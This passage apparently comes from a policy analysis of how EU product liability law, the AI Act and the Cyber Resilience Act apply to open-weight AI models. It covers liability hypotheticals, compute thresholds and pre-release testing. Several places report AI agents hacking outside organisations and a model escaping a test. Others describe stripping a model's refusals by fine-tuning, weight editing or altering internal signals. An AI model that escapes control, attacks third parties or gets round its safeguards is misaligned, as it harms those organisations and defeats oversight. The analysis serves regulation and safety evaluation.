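| Deleted or corrupted private files | Yes, if the loss costs the owner money |
| Deleted or corrupted files that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Property used only for work | No |
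| The defective product itself | No |
| Money lost without any injury or damage | No |
| A privacy breach or discrimination on its own | No |

A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has compensated the victim can take over the claim. An injured person can recover lost wages and medical costs, but compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Manufacturers cannot limit their liability to injured people by contract, so the disclaimers in open-source licences do not defeat these claims.

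### What an injured person has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's design, foreseeable uses and any ability to learn after release, and they do not treat an unsafe product as safe because it comes with a list of warnings.

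This would be hard to prove about a machine learning system when the defendant has all the records, so the European Union's Directive helps claimants. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

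If a defect or causation remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works internally to benefit from this rule. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Responsibility after release

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had supplied the product. The new Directive restricts this defence while the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The manufacturer is then liable for damage caused by a faulty update or by the lack of an update needed for safety, although the Directive does not require anyone to issue updates. If the owner carelessly fails to install an update, a court can reduce or refuse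 compensation.

An open-weight developer can always publish a better version, so it arguably keeps this kind of control for years. But the preamble excuses manufacturers when they can't control whether an update is installed, as is usually the case with downloaded weights.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Claims normally expire ten years after the product enters the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

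### Which countries have passed the law

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most were late. A directive binds governments, and people generally cannot rely on it against a private company until their country has written it into law. The table combines Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, with later news from Germany and Austria. Other countries may have acted since the survey.

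| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's consultation ended on 12 November, and as of 4 December Januschewsky had found no government bill before parliament. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the directive's deadline.

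Countries may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the Directive allows it. It lets them drop the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Finland has long excluded and Germany keeps for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier to show excessive difficulty, and doubts whether the Directive permits that.

### The open-source exemption

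Like the CRA, the Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble treats contributors, open repositories, non-profits and demands for personal data in much the same way as the CRA does.

For companies, though, the exemption may be narrower than under the CRA. The Directive does not repeat the CRA's statement that supply is noncommercial if the manufacturer does not monetise the software, and the Commission's lenient guidance of July 2026 covers only the CRA. The Directive's preamble also says that products given away in a "sponsoring campaign" still have a business character. A technology company that releases a model to attract cloud customers might therefore be exempt under the CRA but liable under the Directive. Januschewsky, who develops software for a small business, has some doubt but would not rely on the exemption even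 for a free tool on a company website. Developers who publish only weights would also have to show that they have "openly shared" the source code, which raises the same difficulties as under the CRA.

When a company builds exempt software into a product and sells it, the company is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A person harmed by a defect can still claim against the company. As under the CRA, the burden falls on a company that has customers and an income and can insure itself.

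### A heater that catches fire

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to make a voice assistant for an electric heater it sells. The owner tells the heater to switch off, but the assistant misinterprets the command and turns the heat up, starting a fire that burns the owner and destroys furniture and a laptop.

The owner can claim for most of the damage, including the burns, the furniture and lost wages, but not for the heater itself. The owner can also claim for the laptop, even if it was also used for work, but not for any work files on it. If the owner had a free backup of the family photos on the laptop, there may be no loss to compensate.

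Users would not expect a heater to get hotter when told to switch off, so the court could presume a defect from the obvious malfunction. A notice that the assistant "may make mistakes" would not help the company much. The court could also presume causation, because the fire is typical of the defect. The company could respond with evidence that faulty wiring in the house started the fire.

The company is liable for the whole heater, including the model. If the model's developer supplied it commercially, and the model itself was defective, the owner could claim the full amount from either the company or the developer. The developer might use a defence available to component makers, arguing that it published a general-purpose model and that the defect lay in the heater's design. Hacker and Holweg think the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from how someone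 else applies its model, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limits.

If the developer is an exempt volunteer group, the company cannot recover any of the compensation from the group under the Directive. A small software firm that sells its component can get similar protection by contract, because the Directive lets the product's manufacturer waive its right to seek reimbursement from the firm. The owner's compensation is not reduced in either case.

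The company also remains responsible after the sale. If the model's developer publishes a version that understands commands better, and safety requires the update, the company should send it to the heaters already in people's homes.

### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a large company outside the EU publishes the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The release is part of the company's business, so the release is not exempt. A stranger downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to attack a hospital. Monitoring equipment in intensive care stops working, and a patient suffers brain damage.

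The directive covers the patient's injury but excludes much of the other harm. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital cannot claim for the ransom, the repairs or the cancelled operations. If the attacker publishes medical records, patients cannot claim for the loss of privacy alone, though a patient who develops a recognised psychological illness might be able to claim for that.

Identifying a defect is harder. The patient never used the model but can still bring a claim, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. The patient could argue that people are entitled to expect companies not to give strangers the means to shut down hospitals. If EU law required the developer to reduce that risk and the developer did not, the patient could ask the court to presume a defect. The court would first have to accept that the duty was a product safety rule meant to prevent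 this kind of injury.

The developer would answer that the model worked as intended and that security teams value the same ability. The Directive treats some misuse as foreseeable use, but the preamble's examples are children and people who lose concentration while operating machinery. In the rule on obvious malfunctions, it refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A court could extend the idea to deliberate crime, since it is easy to predict that criminals would want such a model, but this would go well beyond those examples.

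The patient could instead argue that the weak safeguards were the defect. The developer would say that the safeguards worked at release and the attacker removed them later. The patient's best reply is that safeguards anyone can easily remove were inadequate from the start. But no known method makes an open-weight model's safeguards permanent, so by this argument almost every capable open release would be defective.

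Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced when a third party, such as the attacker, also contributes to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. That example fits the maker of the hospital's software far better than the maker of the model. If the attacker got in through a flaw in that software, the patient has a fairly ordinary claim against its manufacturer. The patient may therefore receive compensation under the Directive while the model's developer pays nothing.

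To win against the developer, the patient would also have to show that the developer's model caused the injury. The developer has no records of what happened on the attacker's computer, so a disclosure order would produce little evidence. Even if the police found the model on that computer, the developer could argue that another open model would have worked too, which is the same dispute over marginal risk. The rule on excessive difficulty lowers the standard of proof, but the patient must still show that causation is likely.

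Anyone who substantially modified the version the attacker used and supplied it commercially could also be sued, because the Directive, like the CRA, treats them as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want the same test of substantial modification to apply under the Directive and the AI Act, so that a company would become a manufacturer under one and a provider under the other at the same time. A hobbyist who posts an altered model for free would normally take on neither role.

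Finally, compensation depends on finding someone who is liable and able to pay. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim against a fulfilment service provider, which the Directive defines as a business that handles goods through services such as warehousing and packaging. A direct download may involve none of these parties. Online marketplaces can be liable in some cases, but a site that hosts free files does not fit those rules well. The attacker is liable under ordinary national law, but the police may never identify them, and they may have no money.

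The Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone.

### Liability as an incentive

The main reason to make developers pay for misuse is that they decide what to publish and know the most about it. A developer that expects to pay for harm has reason to test thoroughly, even if regulators have not yet worked out which tests to require. Santana Gomes argues that liability creates economic incentives that technical safeguards alone do not, but acknowledges that it does not address noncommercial misuse.

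Strict liability also gives companies less reason to avoid testing for fear of what they might find. The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what experts could have discovered, so a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. The disclosure rules slightly weaken this effect, because a court can order a company to produce bad test results but not results from tests it never ran.

The incentive depends on how likely the developer is to have to pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that causes €1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is €10 million. Precautions that cost €2 million and halve the risk would be well worth taking, because they would prevent €5 million of expected harm. But if victims traced the model and won in only one case in twenty, the developer's expected liability would be €500,000, and the precautions would save it only €250,000. If the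 developer also could pay no more than €100 million before going bankrupt, they would save it only €25,000. The incentive is therefore weakest for rare, enormous and untraceable harms, which are the ones people fear most from frontier models.

Liability can also discourage useful releases. A developer that gives a model away receives only a small part of the benefit to hospitals, researchers and small companies. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might keep a model private even when releasing it would do more good than harm.

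### Tiered protection for open releases

The Directive shields developers of open-source software from liability if they supply it noncommercially. For open-weight models, lawmakers could make protection depend on how dangerous the model is and what precautions the developer took. US legislators have faced the related question of who should be liable for modified models.

Developers of models far below any dangerous threshold could be protected from claims over other people's crimes. A frontier developer could earn the same protection by testing a version of its model without refusals before release, letting outsiders check the results, and withholding the weights if the tests showed a serious danger. A frontier developer that skipped the tests or hid the results would not be protected. This would give developers a clear reason to take precautions that they have only a weak incentive to take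 under current law, and would let small projects publish without fear of an unpredictable lawsuit.

However, a shield moves the loss to the victim. A developer might also do just enough to qualify for the shield and ignore dangers that the required tests do not cover. Lawmakers could compensate victims through a fund that frontier developers pay for, which would also help victims who cannot identify the model. The shield should not extend to products built on the model, since the heater's owner needs a claim against the company that sold the heater.

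An EU country acting alone could not introduce such a shield against claims under the Directive, because national law may not limit a manufacturer's liability to injured people. The EU would have to amend the Directive.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the patient could also sue the model's developer for negligence. The patient might not have to prove that the model was defective, but would have to prove that the developer was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used these rules.

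The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which do not yet apply.

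The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models helped revive the debate. In an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of Parliament see a gap in protection when companies run experiments that harm others. The Product Liability Directive would be little help in such a case. A model that escapes from a test has not been released, it is unclear whether testing a model counts as putting it into service, and a company like Hugging Face cannot claim under the directive anyway.

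The AI Act does not fill that gap, because fining a developer does not compensate the people it has harmed. The 2022 proposal would have made fault easier to connect to harm, but it would not have solved the patient's main problem, because it did not settle what a careful developer must do before publishing weights. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Rules based on what a model can do would suit the hospital case better than rules that depend on finding a defect, though a victim would still have to find out which model the attacker used.

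## The EU AI Act's rules for open models

The AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some of the paperwork, unless the model is among the most capable. The open-source exemptions in the CRA and the Product Liability Directive do not depend on capability.

These rules have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They cover models, not the finished AI systems built with them. Open-source systems have a separate exemption, which Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls "surprisingly limited", partly because it excludes prohibited and high-risk systems.

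### What an open licence excuses

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. Providers of qualifying open models are exempt from the two that concern documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the same conditions, a provider outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
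|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that integrate the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
| Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

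According to the guidelines, lawmakers wanted to encourage research and innovation, and they considered developers who publish their weights, architecture and instructions for use to be fairly transparent already. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties on those subjects remain.

The clinic software firm discussed earlier needs to know how a developer tested its model, but the exemption removes the developer's duty to disclose this. An exempt developer must still publish some information about the model's capabilities and limitations, and about how to build it into a system, but it can leave out the detailed test results.

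### Which releases qualify

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or noncommercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a set number of users. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a licence still qualifies if it lets people release their modified versions on closed terms. A business can therefore fine-tune an open model and keep the result to itself.

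Unlike ordinary open-source licences, a qualifying licence may forbid some uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Attackers will ignore such terms, but the terms give a hosting platform a clear reason to remove a modified version of the model that someone advertises for crime.

The AI Act guidelines also allow the developer to verify users' identities before they download the model, provided that it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Under the literal wording of the CRA's preamble, the same check could make a release commercial. The guidelines' approach is more sensible, although a developer that used the personal data it collected for anything beyond security could lose the exemption.

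The developer must not monetise the model. It fails this test if it:

- lets academics use the model free but charges businesses
- makes users buy support to get access
- offers the model only on its own site and charges for access or shows advertisements there

Providers can offer optional support and premium versions as long as the free model remains fully usable. So the start-up that sells hosted access and the technology company that hopes to attract cloud customers would probably both qualify, as they might under the CRA.

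The Act requires public weights but not public training data or code. A typical open-weight release can meet this condition but may not meet the CRA's definition of open-source software, because it lacks source code.

### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

The exemption for open models is based on their transparency, which does not make a dangerous capability less dangerous. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", and weights that anyone can copy spread very easily. An open licence therefore does not excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk from any of its duties.

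The Act classes a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes that a model meets this test if training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that figure or the provider learns that it will, which may be before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

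A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. This rule suits open-weight models, because a user could remove their refusals in an afternoon.

The standard is relative, however, and the Commission expects it to rise as models improve. A developer whose open model is six months behind the best closed ones could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. Yet it may be the most capable model that attackers can run unmonitored. A fixed level of danger would therefore be a better test for open-weight models than how they compare with the most advanced models.

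### Calculating whether a model crosses the threshold

Consider an imaginary open model with a trillion parameters, of which only 40 billion process any given token. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. The Commission uses the earlier rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, for simpler models. For a model of this type, the usual approach is to count only the parameters in use:

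6 × (4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations

So far the model is just below the threshold. The developer then has it write 10 trillion tokens of practice answers, keeps the best tenth and trains the model on those. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, compared with roughly six for training on one.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 |
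| Writing practice answers | 10 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best answers | 1 trillion | 0.24 × 10^24 |
| Total | | About 1.06 × 10^25 |

The model now exceeds the threshold only because the guidelines count the compute used to generate answers that the developer threw away. Without that compute, the total would be about 9.9 × 10^24. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for this model and not notify the Commission.

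Later training by the same developer counts as part of the same model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, so the Commission would probably treat the two as one model and add up the computing power used to train them. A different company that modifies the weights becomes a provider only if it exceeds the one-third threshold described earlier.

Distillation makes it easier to stay below the threshold. Suppose another developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a frontier model. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The computation used to generate those tokens may count too, but the much larger amount used to train the frontier model does not.

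### Article 55 after the weights are public

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

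Under the guidelines, these duties start with the main training run and last throughout the model's life, including its use. After release, developers can keep testing both hosted and open-weight models. When they find a problem, they can add safeguards to a hosted model but can do little to reduce the risk from an open-weight one. The guidelines expect more thorough measures "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", and the most important of these for an open model is the decision to publish it.

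The guidelines also help to settle who is responsible for the risks of fine-tuning. They hold a company that heavily modifies a model responsible for the result, on the ground that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes. Removing refusals is cheap and common, so a developer that tested only the version with its refusals intact would have a weak case that it had assessed the risk properly.

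The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers these duties in more detail. Some of its suggestions are designed for models that the provider still runs. For example, a provider's filters on what users send and what the model returns have no effect on copies running on other people's machines. But the Code also addresses open release, calling for safeguards that suit the way a provider distributes its model and withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. One option it lists is to withhold the weights at first.

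The Code's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends once the provider publishes them. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable for a single model, because nobody needs to steal weights they can download. But it means that a powerful open release can lower the security the Code requires of other companies.

Publishing a model's weights does less to weaken measures inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risk, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that moved everyone to its next project as soon as it published the weights would struggle to show that it had met these requirements. The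 CRA's steward regime, by contrast, lets an organisation end most of its duties by ending its support.

### Who signed the Code

OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, which both publish open weights, signed the Code in 2025. PPC Land reported that Meta, then one of the best-known publishers of open models, said it would not sign.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the law and show that it does in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and access. Signing may also reduce a fine. These incentives to sign are modest for a large company, and weaker still for one that does little business in Europe.

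### How the law reaches Chinese developers

The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based. Under the guidelines, a Chinese company that uploads a model to a public repository accessible in the EU is placing the model on the EU market. The company, not the platform, is the provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must appoint a representative in the EU before placing it on the EU market.

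A company with no office, staff or revenue in Europe may still ignore a fine, but the Commission has more influence over companies that want European business. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) that European firms are turning to Chinese open models because they cost less and run on the firms' own machines. Siemens, for instance, has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. A customer as large as Siemens has good reason to ask whether its supplier complies.

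Huxiu also points out that no Chinese model developer is among the roughly 190 signatories of another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content. That code does not cover dangerous capabilities, but Chinese developers' absence suggests that they are not eager to make voluntary commitments to the EU.

A developer outside the EU can also clearly exclude the European market. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider and would have to assess the systemic risks of a model whose training it never saw. This rule protects the EU market from unassessed models in commercial products, but it does not address attackers who download the weights.

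### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

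The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Open-weight developers may well be among them, but outsiders cannot tell.

The best-known case so far concerns closed models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

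The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it may not fully cover a model that escapes from a laboratory. It clearly applies to an open release once a company has uploaded the weights for people in the EU, but by then the strongest remedies no longer work. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and people could keep downloading the model during those talks.

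The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its AI safety unit had about 40 in the autumn, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

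In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Open weights make test results easier to check, because the AI Office, or anyone else with suitable machines, can download the model and repeat the developer's tests without asking permission. Computing power is harder to check, because the files show the number of parameters but not how many tokens the developer trained the model on.

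### Criticisms from both sides

The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. The threshold can miss a model trained efficiently while applying to an equally capable one that took more compute, and distillation makes this mismatch worse. Compute is also a poor guide to the specific abilities that worry people. A developer that removed all biology from its training data might use as much compute as one that specialised in biology.

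The main argument for the threshold is that a developer can estimate computing power before training starts, which gives the authorities months of warning, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The threshold therefore works better as a trigger for closer examination than as a measure of danger. The Commission can adjust it and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it, but a small office would first have to notice the model, which may happen only after release if the weights are open.

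People can misunderstand a rule even when it uses a simple number. Huxiu reported that Chinese frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more are subject to the full set of duties, but the Act contains no such threshold.

Other critics object to what the Act counts as open. inno3 thinks the Act's wording reflects a narrow understanding of open source in AI. A developer can qualify for the exemption while keeping its data and training code secret, so the developers of Apertus, who published both, get no more relief than a company that published only the weights and the required information. The exemption is meant to reward transparency. If it grew with the amount a developer disclosed, companies would have a reason to publish their data and test results too.

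Some in the open-source world worry about the opposite, that the duties will discourage people from publishing. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". Even for a harmless model, a small team has to write a copyright policy and a summary of its data, and it may need a lawyer to tell whether its licence qualifies for the exemptions.

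This complaint is fair for small projects, though their remaining duties are light. It is weaker for a company that can afford 10^25 operations, since testing costs little compared with training at that scale. Such a company might still keep a model private to avoid having to manage its risks for years after release. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both came out after the duties began to apply, so the rules have not stopped capable open releases. But the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and companies seldom announce a decision not to publish a model.

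### One release under three laws

Suppose a start-up publishes the imaginary model from the calculation above under a standard open-source licence. The start-up releases the weights with basic code and instructions but keeps its training data and training code private. The model is free, and the start-up sells optional hosted access to it.

| Law | Test for the open-source exemption | Likely result |
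|---|---|---|
| CRA | Is the software open source, and does the supplier monetise it? | Exempt if the weights count as openly shared software; otherwise the start-up may be a manufacturer |
| AI Act | Does the licence qualify, are the weights public and free, and is the model below the level of systemic risk? | Not exempt, because training took more than 10^25 operations |
| Product Liability Directive | Is the software open source and supplied outside a commercial activity? | Probably not exempt, because the release supports the start-up's business |

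The start-up could therefore have no duties under the CRA, have to test the model for dangerous capabilities under the AI Act, and be liable under the Directive if a defect in the model injures someone. If it had used slightly less computing power, it would probably have had an almost equally capable model and no duty to test it.

The AI Act's capability test also has a gap that the table does not show. The Act's duties fall only on those who place a model on the market, which the Act, like the CRA, defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer group that published the same model with no business behind it might have no duties under any of the three laws, not even the AI Act's duty to test for dangerous capabilities, which is the EU's only such duty for open models. The guidelines do not discuss this case, which is unlikely while training costs so much.

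## Checks before release: conformity assessment, thresholds and licences

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still retrain the model, give a few outsiders early access or keep it private. A check at this stage matters more for an open-weight model than for ordinary software, which developers can repair with a later update. EU product law has long relied on a pre-release check called the conformity assessment.

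### How the CRA checks products before sale

Under Article 32 of the CRA, manufacturers can assess most products themselves. For some riskier ones, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. The notified body either examines the product's design or audits the manufacturer's quality system.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
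|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Computer games, photo editors | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems, smart door locks | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | A notified body, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

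Article 32(5) makes an exception for open-source software. A company that sells an open-source firewall can do its own assessment, as it could for an ordinary product, if it publishes the technical documentation when it places the firewall on the market. The exception covers both classes of important products but not critical ones. It mainly helps companies that sell open-source products, since volunteers outside the CRA need no assessment.

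The documentation describes the product's design, the manufacturer's risk assessment and vulnerability handling, and the test results. Other manufacturers keep these files and show them to the authorities on request. The idea behind the exception seems to be that customers, researchers and competitors can partly replace the notified body if they can read both the code and the file. This is a reasonable trade, but it does not guarantee that anyone will read them. The flaw behind Log4Shell was in Log4j's public code for about eight years before it became widely known.

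### Whether public documentation could replace an outside check

General-purpose AI models are not on the CRA's lists, although smart home assistants are. The Commission can add categories, and one criterion in Article 7 is whether a product's function could disrupt or damage a large number of other products. A model that is good at hacking might loosely fit that description. But a notified body would then check only whether the model itself was secure, because the CRA's requirements cover only a product's own security.

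Suppose lawmakers wrote separate requirements for dangerous capabilities and kept the rule in Article 32(5). The developer of an open-weight model could then avoid an outside check by publishing its technical documentation. For flaws, this would work much as it does for a firewall. A hospital could read how the developer tested the model's resistance to hidden instructions, and a researcher could repeat the tests.

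A file on dangerous capabilities is harder to publish safely. A thorough one would explain which extra training made the model better at planning a biological attack, which requests got past its refusals and where it still made mistakes. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could use the file as a manual. If the developer left out the hazardous parts, outsiders could not tell whether the file's conclusions were sound. Requiring publication would also tempt developers to test less, since they would then have fewer dangerous findings to disclose.

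The timing is also wrong for open-weight models, because Article 32(5) allows the documentation to appear on the same day as the product. A company can correct its firewall if a reader finds a mistake in the file a week later. But if a reader finds that a developer badly underestimated its model's ability to write malicious software, attackers may already have had the weights for a week.

A better arrangement would split the file. The developer would publish a summary of the tests' methods, scores and main limits. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss without releasing its modified versions. The developer would also give the full file to a public body some weeks before release. This would keep much of the benefit of openness but lose the lighter procedure, because an outside body would again have to do the checking.

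### Testing what other people could make of the model

A conformity assessment normally examines the product that the manufacturer intends to ship. For an open-weight model, that is the version with its refusals intact, which an attacker would not use. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, wrote their November 2026 framework around this problem. They recommend judging a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after modifying it.

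Before training, the developer would estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that this difference grows as models get larger. After training, the developer would try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights directly and altering its internal signals while it runs. Outside auditors would also need the weights, because they cannot imitate these attacks by sending the model questions.

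Some safeguards that look strong fail this kind of test. "Unlearning" methods, for example, train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the best of these methods, which suggests that they had hidden the knowledge without removing it. A developer that only asked the model questions would have thought the methods worked.

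The framework distinguishes four kinds of people who might misuse a model:

- ordinary users, who rely on tricks and tools that others have published
- skilled developers with a single powerful machine
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model
- groups with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own

A pre-release test that covers only ordinary users would be inadequate, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for everyone else.

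Zhang found that developers often leave such assumptions about attackers vague. Suppose one company tests whether its model helps a biology graduate with a month to spare, and another tests whether its model helps a funded laboratory over two years. Both might report "no significant help", although they tested different things. Zhang proposes describing the imagined attacker by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix this description before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see its results. A regulator could easily adopt this approach, which would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient attacker afterwards.

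Tse and colleagues think that simulated attacks give a tighter upper limit on what an attacker could achieve than ordinary tests do. They are probably too optimistic, since a simulated attack shows only what the testers managed. A team with better data or newer training methods may get further, as Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 suggests. The framework also calls for new tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the form of release. Without that rule, a developer could test an early version and publish a much stronger one.

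### Thresholds and the burden of proof

Test results lead to a decision only if someone has settled what counts as too dangerous. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases the model in stages, to approved users or through hosted access |
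| Red | The model crosses a "red line", for example in cyberattack or biology | Suspends or postpones release |

They set the boundaries by weighing four things: the settings where people will use the model, the people who might cause harm, the model's abilities, and society's capacity to withstand the damage. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. A model that is too dangerous this year could therefore be acceptable in three years if, by then, companies that make DNA to order screen every order. The thresholds should also be lower for open weights than for closed models, because a closed model's provider can still filter requests and cut off users.

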